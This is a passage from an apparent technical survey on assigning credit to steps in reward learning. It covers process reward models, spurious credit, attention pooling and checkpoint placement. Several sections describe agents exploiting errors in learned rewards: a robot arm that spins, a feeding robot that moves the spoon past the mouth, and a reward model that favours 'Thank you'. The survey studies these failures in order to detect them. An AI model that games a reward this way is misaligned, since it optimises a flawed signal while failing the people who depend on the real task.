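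They then put false passes back in by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones that kept the label "correct". The average fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, so false passes at this rate explain little of the gap to the 40.2 in the main experiment. The newer base model and the different solutions probably matter more. Real false passes could also do more damage than these random ones if the same wrong method keeps producing the right answer.

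A further test used MMLU-Pro-CoT, a set of written solutions in 14 subjects including law, chemistry and psychology. The researchers again derived each solution's label from step labels. The pooling method scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for training on every step label. So training on one label per solution gave most of the benefit of training on every step label. But both models wrongly found errors in about two thirds of the correct solutions.

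### Labelling steps with rollouts

An older approach labels every step before training starts. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the *completer*, continues the solution from that step N times. The *soft* estimate is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the *hard* estimate is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

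They labelled about 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step and the hard estimate. Reinforcement learning with step scores from a process reward model trained on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on the MATH benchmark. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

However, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, such labels measure how likely the completer is to succeed, not whether the step is correct. The hard estimate can be wrong in either direction. If the completer recovers from a faulty step in 20% of its attempts, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 83% of the time, and the step counts as good. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the step counts as bad.

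*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels with human labels on part of PRM800K, using seven completers with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two kinds of label agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, and the F1 scores were between 0.52 and 0.70. Larger completers did no better, perhaps because a stronger model fails less often after a correct step but also recovers more often from a faulty one.

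Some of this noise can be removed. Xie and colleagues had a language model read the successful continuations and reject any that explicitly corrected the step in question, which raised the labels' agreement with people to between 66.7% and 71.0%. They also trained a process reward model on the cleaned labels, replaced labels that differed sharply from its predictions, and trained again. A 7B model averaged 30.4 on ProcessBench with the original rollout labels, 44.3 after the first correction, and 57.4 after both.

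Jia, Fang and colleagues object to rollouts because a step's score then depends on what comes after it. Their own method is partly open to the same objection. With unlimited rollouts, the hard estimate would mark a prefix as wrong exactly when no continuation succeeds. The pooling method, in the ideal case of its theorem, flags exactly the prefixes that never lead to a correct solution. Under these conditions, both methods would miss a faulty prefix that sometimes leads to the right answer. Pooling's practical advantage is that it takes less computation, since it needs no continuations, whereas eight rollouts per step mean about 80 for a ten-step solution.

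### Scoring sentences separately

Maximum pooling collapses only when the last instance contains all the others. *FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind project, avoids this by treating each sentence or step as a separate instance. The model sees each instance with the question but without the earlier steps. For mathematics, the pooled score is the lowest step score.

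They found that fitting the labels of whole solutions was not enough, and added two further parts:

1. *Priors* are rough guesses about the steps that need no labels. One is the similarity between a step and the question, and another is the similarity between pairs of steps, on the theory that similar steps tend to have the same label. The loss penalises predictions that stray from these guesses.
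2. *Pseudo-labels* turn the model's predictions into definite labels that agree with the known outcome. Every step of a correct solution counts as correct. In an incorrect solution, the labels follow the predictions, but if the model approved every step, the one it was least sure of becomes the error. A new model then trains on these labels.

The evaluation on PRM800K measured the probability that a model scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Fitting the solution labels alone gave 0.562. The full method gave 0.593 using 98,000 solution labels, and training on 663,000 step labels gave 0.652.

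Makhija and colleagues describe this as 90% of the supervised performance, but that figure includes the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. Above that baseline, the method gained about 61% as much as step labels did. All three numbers are low, partly because, as they acknowledge, a step is hard to judge without the steps before it. The approach is better suited to tasks where sentences can be judged more independently. On the task of finding unsupported sentences in summaries from the AquaMuSe data set, the full method scored 0.815 and full supervision scored 0.878.

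Even weak step scores helped with training. A language model trained on them reached 24.2% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 18.9% when trained on judgements of whole solutions.

### Allowing for repairs

Prefix labels that can only change from correct to wrong don't fit models that notice and fix their own mistakes. Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest deleting retracted material from each prefix before judging it, but they didn't test this. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repairs into the model. For each step, it predicts a probability $b_t$ that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability $f_t$ that it fixes invalid reasoning. The probability $g_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step t is then

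$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,f_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

If no step fixes an earlier mistake, $g_H$ is the product of the probabilities $1-b_t$, as in the earlier product rule. If steps can fix earlier mistakes, a passing solution no longer implies that all of its steps were correct.

This flexibility makes pass-or-fail labels less informative. A solution with no mistakes and one with a repaired mistake end in the same state, so the label can't distinguish them. The signal also fades with distance. Being valid rather than invalid after step t changes the probability of a valid ending by

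$$\prod_{j=t+1}^{H} (1-b_j-f_j).$$

If each later step has a 5% chance of breaking the reasoning and a 5% chance of fixing it, only 12% of the difference remains after 20 steps. Emadi analysed the same kind of fading.

Gan and colleagues therefore combined 20% of PRM800K's step-labelled solutions with three times as many solutions that had only outcome labels. When a language model used the resulting scores to decide which partial solutions to continue, its results were 5.6% better on average than with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established process reward model.

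### Using what the model already knows

Language models can often recognise a mistake in a solution without special training. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this ability works without labels. For each possible position of the first mistake, they write out the solution with a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. They then add up a language model's log probabilities for those signs and treat the position with the highest total as the most plausible.

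One method scores several solutions together in one text, so that the judgements on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. This created a new shortcut, because the joint score could be high whenever every solution had its mistake in the same position, whatever the solutions contained. After correcting for this, the method trains a process reward model to choose positions with high joint scores.

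With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the trained model had F1 scores of 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench. The same model without the training, scoring each solution separately, had F1 scores of 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6. The trained model also matched one trained on PRM800K's step labels at choosing the best of eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.1% and 60.0% respectively.

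Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, returned to pass-or-fail labels but used them differently. Their model first reasons in writing about a solution, then marks each step as valid or invalid, and finally gives a verdict on whether the solution is correct. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The model writes several assessments of each solution, and training makes the whole of each assessment with the right verdict more likely, including its step marks. The hope is that careful checking of steps leads to more right verdicts, so that training on verdicts also improves the checking.

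The results are the best here by a wide margin. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the average ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 60.3 to 85.2, and that of the non-thinking version from 63.8 to 77.7. With the non-thinking version, implicit process rewards reached 26.7 using the same number of labels and 41.5 using 197,000.

| Method | Labels | Base model | ProcessBench average |
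|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted sum | Final answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 40.2 |
| Joint scoring | None | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48.4 |
| Corrected rollout labels | Final answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4 |
| Softmax-weighted sum | Whether people found any error | Qwen3-4B | 64.3 |
| Written checks, before training | None | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 60.3 |
| Written checks, after training | Pass or fail | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 85.2 |

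The base models differ too much to rank the methods from this table. But before any training on labels, a recent 4B model that writes out its checks scores 20 points higher than the older 7B pooling model. Much of the ability to locate mistakes therefore comes from the base model, and training on the labels improves it.

The written reasoning appears to be essential. When Fan and colleagues had the non-thinking model output its marks and verdict without reasoning first, training raised its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

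They also derive a minimum amount of information that the written reasoning must contain about the step labels, but this theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Suppose half of all solutions fail, the model can't tell which ones without reasoning, its verdicts are right 90% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome. The minimum is then about 0.53 bits. But a text containing only the verdict would meet this bound, since knowing that a solution failed gives some information about its steps. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the collapse that ruined maximum pooling.

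Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct drifted in that direction during training. Its verdicts on whole solutions kept improving, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version already trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, improved on both. Fan and colleagues recommend starting with a model that already reasons well step by step. They also suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the written assessments get shorter, which can be checked without step labels.

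The gains were smaller when the episodes were records of agents searching the web, calling software tools or serving customers. The thinking model's accuracy at finding the first bad step rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail by never taking a necessary action, in which case its record may contain no wrong step.

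## Why does credit fall on the wrong steps, and do attention weights prevent it?

A reward model that predicts episode labels well may still assign *spurious credit*, meaning reward or blame for a step that accompanies the outcome but does not account for it. One proposed remedy is *attention*, which lets a network learn how much weight to give each step.

### Sources of spurious credit

Credit can fall on the wrong steps when steps always occur together, as with the kitchen robot that wiped the floor only after a spill. The same problem can arise when an event always occurs in the same surroundings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lies to the right. Running right and collecting the coin then earn the same reward, so an agent can learn to run right and ignore the coin.

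A model can also penalise a consequence of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. Suppose a robot retracts its arm whenever it drops a cup, and its camera captures every retraction but only 60% of the drops. Penalising visible drops accounts for 60% of the failures, while penalising retractions accounts for all of them, so training favours penalising retractions. A robot trained on these rewards would stop retracting its arm but keep dropping cups.

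Surface features such as length and style can attract credit because they vary with the difficulty of the task. Suppose a language model sometimes checks its work, and does so mostly on hard problems:

| Problems | Share of solutions with a check | Pass rate without a check | Pass rate with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| All, half of each kind | 45% | 77% | 46% |

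Checking helps on both kinds of problem, but checked solutions pass far less often overall than unchecked ones. A reward model that cannot judge difficulty would therefore penalise checking. It might also penalise long solutions, or phrases such as "let me verify", because these occur alongside checks. More data of the same kind would not correct this, because it would contain the same pattern.

### Early experiments on causal confusion

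*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied these errors systematically in three simulated robot tasks. The researchers recorded episodes from a skilled policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and a program compared the episodes by their true returns. A small neural network learned step rewards from 52,326 such comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned rewards and another on the true ones.

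| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned rewards | Success rate, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between them matched the true distance. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance. But this distance becomes negative and keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

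The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the recordings, high speed was associated with slightly higher reward. Spinning was much faster than any movement in the recordings, so a small error in the learned reward became a large one. The learned reward gave the spinning policy a return of 45.0 and the policy trained on true rewards a return of 3.4, but their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6. The training algorithm had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the failure came from errors in that reward.

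Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help the feeding robot, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward also depends on. Hiding a relevant input did more damage. In separate runs, the feeding robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received information about the food and 4.0% when it did not. A robot trained on the true rewards succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information, so only the reward model needed it.

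These failures did not lower accuracy on new comparisons. When Tien and colleagues simulated people who chose inconsistently, or who skipped pairs of poor episodes, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. Even comparing the learned rewards with the true rewards could be misleading. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true rewards than those learned from perfect labels on steps like those in the recordings, but further away on the steps that the trained agents later took.

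These were small networks with simulated labels, but larger models have made similar errors. The process reward model that gave high scores to "Thank you" was trained on human labels for every step, so spurious credit can occur even with step labels.

### How attention pooling works

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, wanted a pooling function that could adapt to the data, unlike the maximum or the mean. In their method, a network first turns each step t into an *embedding* $z_t$, a list of numbers that describes it. The model then takes a weighted average of the embeddings:

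$$\bar z = \sum_{t=1}^{H} a_t z_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V z_t)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V z_j)\}}.$$

Training sets the vector w and the matrix V. The weights $a_t$ are positive and add up to 1. A second network g turns the average $\bar z$ into a prediction for the whole episode, and training fits this prediction to the label.

Ilse and colleagues hoped that high attention weights would identify the instances responsible for a positive label. They tested this on images, including microscope slides of tissue, where a doctor would want to know which region led to the diagnosis. But they described the weights only as a proxy for instance scores, because the model never predicts a label for a single instance.

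### A correct prediction with the weight on the wrong step

Suppose every episode has two steps. The robot reaches for a cup in the same way each time, then grips it either firmly or loosely, and succeeds exactly when the grip is firm. The embeddings are (1, 0) for reaching, (0, 1) for a firm grip and (0, −1) for a loose one. The model gives reaching an attention weight of 0.9 and either grip a weight of 0.1. The network g multiplies the second number of the weighted average embedding by 50 and converts the result x into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-x})$.

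| Episode | Weight on reaching | Weight on grip | Average embedding | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, firm grip | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 99.3% |
| Reach, loose grip | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.7% |

Both predictions are right, although 90% of the weight is on a step that never varies and so cannot explain any difference in outcome. The labels do not rule this out, because any grip weight *a* between 0 and 1 gives exactly the same predictions when the multiplier is 5/*a*. The weights the model learns therefore depend on its design, starting point and training settings.

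The example also shows why a weight is not a reward. The firm and loose grips have the same weight, although one causes success and the other failure. The weights add up to 1 in every episode, whether its score is 2 or 20, so they cannot represent how much each step added.

*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) raised similar objections about tissue slides. A harmless region that looks like cancer may get a high weight because it provides evidence against cancer. When there are several possible diagnoses, a weight does not show which one a region supports. Two regions may also have moderate weights but provide strong evidence together, because g combines them afterwards. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) adds that regions with low weights can still contribute substantially to the prediction, because g is non-linear.

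### Models that break the multiple-instance assumption

Attention pooling can also break the standard multiple-instance assumption by treating the absence of some instance as evidence that a bag is positive. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tested whether popular models satisfy the assumption.

In the first test, an easily recognised bait appears in every negative training bag and in no positive one. A model can learn either the correct rule, which looks for positive instances, or the easier rule that a bag is positive unless it contains the bait. In the test data, the bait moves to the positive bags, so a model that learned the easier rule gets every bag wrong. For robots, the bait could be a chime that sounds in every successful training episode. A model might then treat silence as evidence of an error.

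The score was the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test. Raff and Holt trained five of the most prominent neural network designs on 100,000 bags. Four of them, including attention pooling, had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test. The fifth barely learned the training data. A network called mi-Net, which takes the maximum of its instance scores, had a test AUC of 1.000, as did CausalMIL, a newer model designed around the assumption.

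Failing such a test proves that a model's design allows it to learn the wrong rule. It doesn't show how often models do so on ordinary data, because the bait was deliberately made easier to learn than the true signal. Passing proves less, since one older method that ignores the multiple-instance assumption by design also passed, as did maximum pooling, which collapses on reasoning prefixes.

### Additive and conjunctive pooling

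Two repairs change the order of operations so that the model produces a score for each step. Up to constant factors, the three designs are:

$$\text{attention: } g\Big(\sum_t a_t z_t\Big), \qquad \text{additive: } \sum_t g(a_t z_t), \qquad \text{conjunctive: } \frac{1}{H}\sum_t a_t\, g(z_t).$$

Javed and colleagues proposed *additive pooling*, which applies g to each weighted embedding separately and adds up the results to get the episode's score. Each step therefore has a signed contribution to the score. In the example above, reaching contributes 0 and a loose grip contributes 50 × (−0.1) = −5, which is the correct explanation. On tissue slides, the contributions matched a pathologist's markings better than attention weights did.

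They also claimed that each contribution is proportional to the instance's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in the score when the instance is added to those before it, over every possible order of the instances. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, found an error in the proof. It treats a weighted embedding as if it belonged to one instance alone, even though the weight depends on all the others.

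In the cup example, removing the reach from a failed episode raises the loose grip's weight from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the score from −5 to −50. The Shapley values are 22.5 for the reach and −27.5 for the grip, while the additive contributions are 0 and −5. The additive contributions describe exactly how the model computed this score, but they do not predict how the score would change if a step were missing.

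Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed the version of *conjunctive pooling* above. It scores each embedding before applying the weight, so the weights cannot change the input to g. A step contributes much only if both its weight and its score are large. They computed each weight separately and did not require the weights to add up to 1, which avoids the problem with missing steps in the cup example.

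They tested the pooling designs on artificial web-traffic data with patterns planted at known positions. The best model used conjunctive pooling and classified 94.0% of the series correctly. It generally found the right regions but often marked only parts of them, such as the start and end of a period with no traffic. Their networks also padded both ends of each series with zeros, which drew spurious credit to the first and last moments. Repeating the edge values instead reduced the problem.

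*Sea-Net* (2026) lists three limitations of conjunctive pooling. All classes share one set of weights, the weights are not normalised over time, and the mean dilutes a few decisive moments in a long series. The web-traffic series had 1,008 time points, so one moment would need a weighted score of 5,040 to change the final score by 5.

Neither repair enforces the weakest-link rule. Scores can be negative, so either model could give every ordinary step a small positive score for "error" and the chime a large negative one, which is the forbidden rule from the first unit test. With signed contributions, a developer who inspected the scores could at least see the mistake.

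### Which designs can learn about single instances?

Jang and Kwon also asked which designs allow a model that learns to classify bags to learn about instances too. Their central condition concerns the *risk*, or expected error, of the best possible model. For instances that may depend on one another, the bag's risk must be a weighted average of the instances' risks:

$$\inf R_{\text{bag}} = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \inf R_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

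In practice, they require an instance's prediction to depend only on its own features, though other instances may affect its weight. Attention and additive pooling violate this requirement because they multiply the embedding by the weight before passing it to g. Averaging unweighted instance predictions satisfies it, but they prove that this works only when instances are independent. They conclude that, of the designs, only conjunctive pooling works in general.

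They tested this on bags of handwritten digits. The table gives F1 scores averaged over classes, followed by the AUC.

| Design | Bags: F1 | Instances: F1 | Bags: AUC | Instances: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| TransMIL (repeated attention) | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Additive pooling | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

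TransMIL was the best at classifying bags, so a developer who chose a model by its bag accuracy would have picked it, even though it was the worst at classifying instances.

If two steps always occur together, the episode labels don't determine which one deserves the credit. The theorem therefore cannot mean that conjunctive pooling recovers the true step labels from every dataset.

Another result, which matters more for agents, is Jang and Kwon's proof that a model cannot learn about instances if it extracts their features with a recurrent network, such as an LSTM. On the web-traffic data, they measured how well models ranked the planted time points, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Conjunctive pooling scored 0.676 without a recurrent memory, 0.523 when only the step predictions used one, and 0.714 when only the weights did.

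But in the Key task, where a step's true reward depended on earlier steps, the recurrent networks recovered step rewards better than a network that saw each step alone. The theorem assumes that an instance's label depends only on its own features, which is true of a handwritten digit but often not of a step in an episode. When earlier steps affect the reward, a developer has to give the network that history and accept the risk that its memory will move credit to the wrong step.

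### Attention in reward learning

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, brought attention weights to reward learning. Their model predicts which of two stretches of behaviour a person will prefer. Each stretch has the score

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the steps up to t, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole stretch. The weights add up to 1. The idea was that people pay particular attention to remarkable moments, so those moments should count for more.

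The human preferences came from the researchers themselves, who gave between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. The table shows the average scores of agents trained on the learned rewards. The recurrent model is the kind that Early, Bewley and colleagues used, adapted to preferences.

| Rewards used for training | Maze navigation | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
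| Recurrent model | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| True rewards | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

These results are about policies. For evidence about steps, Kim and colleagues plotted the rewards and weights for one successful and one failed stretch in the maze, but they did not measure step accuracy. The weights rose sharply at events such as the agent turning towards the goal or flipping over.

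The agents also never used the attention weights, because training used only $\hat r_t$. The better policies may therefore result more from the transformer's use of history than from its attention weights, and these comparisons do not separate the two effects.

Dropping the weights can be risky. Suppose a two-step stretch has weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and rewards of 1 and −50, which gives a score of 0.49. Equal weights with rewards of 1.98 and −1 give the same score, so both versions predict the same preference. But without the weights, the rewards add up to −49 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. The preferences barely constrain the reward of a step with a weight near zero, yet without the weights the agent receives that reward in full.

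Other methods use attention to divide an existing score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses attention weights to spread a reward model's score for a complete response over its tokens. In the simplest form, token t receives $a_t R$, where $a_t$ is its attention weight and R is the score. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign. A false sentence in a good response therefore receives a positive reward, which is large if the sentence has high attention weights. The token relevance weights described earlier have the same limitation.

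Redistributing reward within each response doesn't change the best policy as long as the response's total reward stays the same, even if the weights are random. A good policy therefore isn't evidence that the weights were right. *RED* (2024) compares its redistribution with the attention method by the average reward and win rate of the resulting language models, but neither measures whether the right tokens received the credit.

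*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) takes its attention weights from a model that predicts future states. It uses them to divide an estimated return among the steps, but explicitly does not treat them as rewards, because a step can be important for predicting the future without being good. A penalty then draws the learned rewards towards these shares while the reward model also fits people's preferences.

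In reasoning, Jia, Fang and colleagues did measure step accuracy, and attention pooling was worse at locating first mistakes than their softmax-weighted sum. They warn that attention can put all its weight on the last prefix. With their softmax-weighted sum, a prefix can have the highest weight only if the model also gives it the highest probability of being wrong. The weights therefore can't be set separately from the predictions, as they were when the wrong step got the weight in the cup example, though the predictions themselves can still be wrong.

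### Checking whether credit is in the right place

No pooling design guarantees correct credit, so developers need to test their trained model. The checks below go roughly from the most direct to the most resource-intensive.

1. **Compare with held-out step labels.** Ask people to mark the first mistake in, say, 100 failed episodes that the model has not seen. The measured accuracy will then typically be within about five percentage points of the true figure. Compare it with a trivial rule, such as always blaming the last step. Include episodes from the newest policy, since the rewards that Tien and colleagues studied looked accurate on old behaviour and failed on new behaviour.

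2. **Plant a decoy.** Add a harmless, easily recognised step to the training episodes, such as a flashing light or a neutral sentence, and see whether it gets credit. If the label follows the weakest-link rule, the decoy can appear in every good episode and no bad one, as in Raff and Holt's test. If the label is a sum, that would be unfair, because the decoy would be a reasonable explanation of the scores. Put it in 80% of the high-scoring episodes and 20% of the low-scoring ones instead, so that the real steps still explain the scores better.

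3. **Remove one step at a time.** Delete a step from the record and compare the change in the model's prediction with the credit it gave that step. Early et al. (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, found that methods which work with any model identified the important instances up to 30% more accurately than models' built-in explanations. However, editing the record tests only whether the credit matches the model's own reasoning. A model that wrongly blames the retracting arm would pass. Replaying the episode without the step, as *TrajEvolve* does, tests the real effect.

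4. **Retrain with new random seeds.** This is the same comparison as for additive step rewards, and agreement between runs can again be misleading. In the feeding task, each new network would find the same shortage of episodes with the spoon behind the patient's head.

5. **Train a policy on the recovered rewards.** Then collect new episode labels for its behaviour. If the predicted return rises while the labels get worse, the agent has found steps that the model overvalues. Adding these episodes to the training data can correct the error, because they contain combinations of steps that the old data lacked. A policy that does well is still only weak evidence that the right steps get the credit.

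## What do labels on segments or single steps add?

A *segment label* is a judgement on a contiguous part of an episode, such as a score for the first half of a robot's run. The shortest segment is a single step. Segment labels can help separate the rewards of individual steps when episode labels alone can't. Each segment label also depends on fewer steps than an episode label, so it gives more information about each step.

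### Cutting between tied steps

The first three episodes of the kitchen robot determine the total value of a spill and a wipe, −2, but not the value of each. Suppose the steps of episode 3 came in the order fetch, spill, wipe, idle, and a person gives the first two a combined score of −1. A fetch is worth 2, so the spill must be worth −3 and the wipe 1. A score for the middle two steps would add no information, because the first three episodes already determine that it is −2.

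A segment has a count vector, just as an episode does. If scores are exact, labeling a segment adds information only when its count vector is not a weighted sum of the count vectors already scored. For example, if an episode's total is known, scoring both halves adds no more than scoring one, because the other half's score follows by subtraction.

Cuts also limit how far reward can shift along an episode. If rewards may depend on time, labels on complete episodes of H steps cannot rule out H − 1 independent shifts of reward between time steps. Cutting every episode into k segments at the same places leaves H − k, because reward can still shift within each segment. Varying the cuts rules out every shift if each of the H − 1 possible places gets a cut in at least one episode. With 20-step episodes, 19 episodes with one cut each, all in different places, rule out all 19 shifts, while any number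 of episodes cut only in the middle rule out one.

Under the weakest-link rule, labels on the robot's whole episodes could never show that wiping is harmless, because wiping occurred only in bad episodes. If a person judges the second half of episode 3 separately and calls it good, that label shows the wipe is harmless, but the person has to ignore the earlier spill. A label on a prefix would not help, since every prefix that contains the wipe also contains the spill.

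### Shorter segments and cleaner labels

Suppose that 10% of steps are bad, independently of one another, and each step gets the label of its segment. If a 50-step episode is a single segment, a good step gets the wrong label 99.4% of the time. Cutting the episode into ten 5-step segments lowers this to 34%.

This takes ten times as many judgements, so it's fairer to compare the information per judgement. A label of "good" means that every step in the segment is good. If a fraction p of steps is bad, labelling a segment of L steps confirms an average of $L(1-p)^L$ of them as good.

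| Steps per segment | Steps cleared per label, 10% bad | Steps cleared per label, 1% bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 30 |

The best segment length is about 1/p steps, where p is the fraction of steps that are bad. That is ten steps when 10% are bad and 100 when 1% are. If errors are rare, splitting a 50-step episode into segments therefore wastes judgements, unless a short segment takes much less time to judge than the whole episode.

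These labels help most when success requires every step to be right. In the hidden-code example with 20 steps, a random policy needs about a million episodes on average to produce one success. If each 5-step segment gets its own pass or fail, the policy matches any given segment once in 32 attempts on average, and it takes about 66 episodes on average to match each of the four at least once. The number of episodes needed then grows exponentially with segment length instead of episode length.

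The gain is smaller for sums. On the two-action chain from the section on additive rewards, suppose each segment of L steps gets a score of either 0 or L that is right on average. The same rough calculation gives $L^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With H = 20 and ε = 1, cutting each episode into four segments reduces the number of episodes from 160,000 to 10,000 and judgements from 160,000 to 40,000.

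### Where to put checkpoints

Emadi asks where in a long process to place a limited number of *checkpoints*. A checkpoint is a judgement of the state of the work at one moment, such as whether a proof is still on track. The signal from a step then has to survive only until the next checkpoint, not until the end. If L is the longest gap without a checkpoint, judging the hardest step takes at least

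$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{L}\,\Delta^2}$$

episodes, where η is the contraction rate and Δ² the signal strength, as before.

If the signal fades at the same rate everywhere, even spacing is best. With m checkpoints there are m + 1 gaps whose lengths add up to H, so the longest gap is at least H/(m + 1). Even spacing achieves this minimum, rounded up to a whole step.

In the example of a 50-stage semiconductor process, 10,000 wafers could reveal the quality of stages up to about 48 steps from the end. One checkpoint at stage 25 brings every stage within reach. Emadi prices a final test at $10 per wafer and an intermediate inspection at $50. Inspecting all 10,000 wafers once would therefore bring the total to $600,000, which is a poor use of the checkpoint, because the bound also falls sharply:

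| Checkpoints | Longest gap | Wafers needed, at least | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 13,700 | $137,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 236 | $14,200 |
| 4 | 10 | 21 | $4,400 |
| 9 | 5 | 10 | $4,600 |
| 49 | 1 | 5 | $12,300 |

These are lower bounds, so a real study would need more wafers. But they suggest that the first few checkpoints save the most, and that inspecting every stage can cost more than inspecting a few.

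When the signal fades faster at some steps than at others, Emadi measures the distance between two points by adding up $\ln(1/\eta_t)$ over the steps between them. A greedy rule places each checkpoint as late as possible while keeping its distance from the last one within the limit set by the available labels. No schedule that meets this limit uses fewer checkpoints.

In one example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, and the contraction rate is 0.6 for the first 11 contacts and 0.95 afterwards. With 1,000 customers, the greedy rule needs one checkpoint, which it places after contact 16.

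However, the greedy rule minimises the number of checkpoints, not the number of labels. A checkpoint after contact 7 would divide the distance almost equally and, by the same formula, reduce the minimum number of customers from about 960 to about 155. A developer who has already decided how many checkpoints to use should therefore balance the distances.

The number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the process, H. If the number of episodes can grow only polynomially with H, the longest gap can grow only like log H, so the number of checkpoints must grow at least like H/log H. For example, if a developer can label H² episodes, and the contraction rate and signal strength are those of the semiconductor example, a 50-step process needs 1 checkpoint, a 500-step process needs 7, and a 5,000-step process needs 52.

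In a simulation with 20 steps, three evenly spaced checkpoints had a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three other schedules. These errors equal $1 - 0.9^L$ for the longest gap L in each schedule, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the signal fades this way in practice. Even spacing is a sensible default because nobody has measured the contraction rate at each step of a language model's reasoning well enough to use the greedy rule.

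### Early comparisons of step and outcome labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of step labels and final-answer labels for language models. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Annotators, who could see a reference solution, marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers alone. The solver generated 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model or a majority vote chose among them.

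| Training of the solver | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
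| Reinforcement learning on outcome-trained model's scores | Outcome-trained model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

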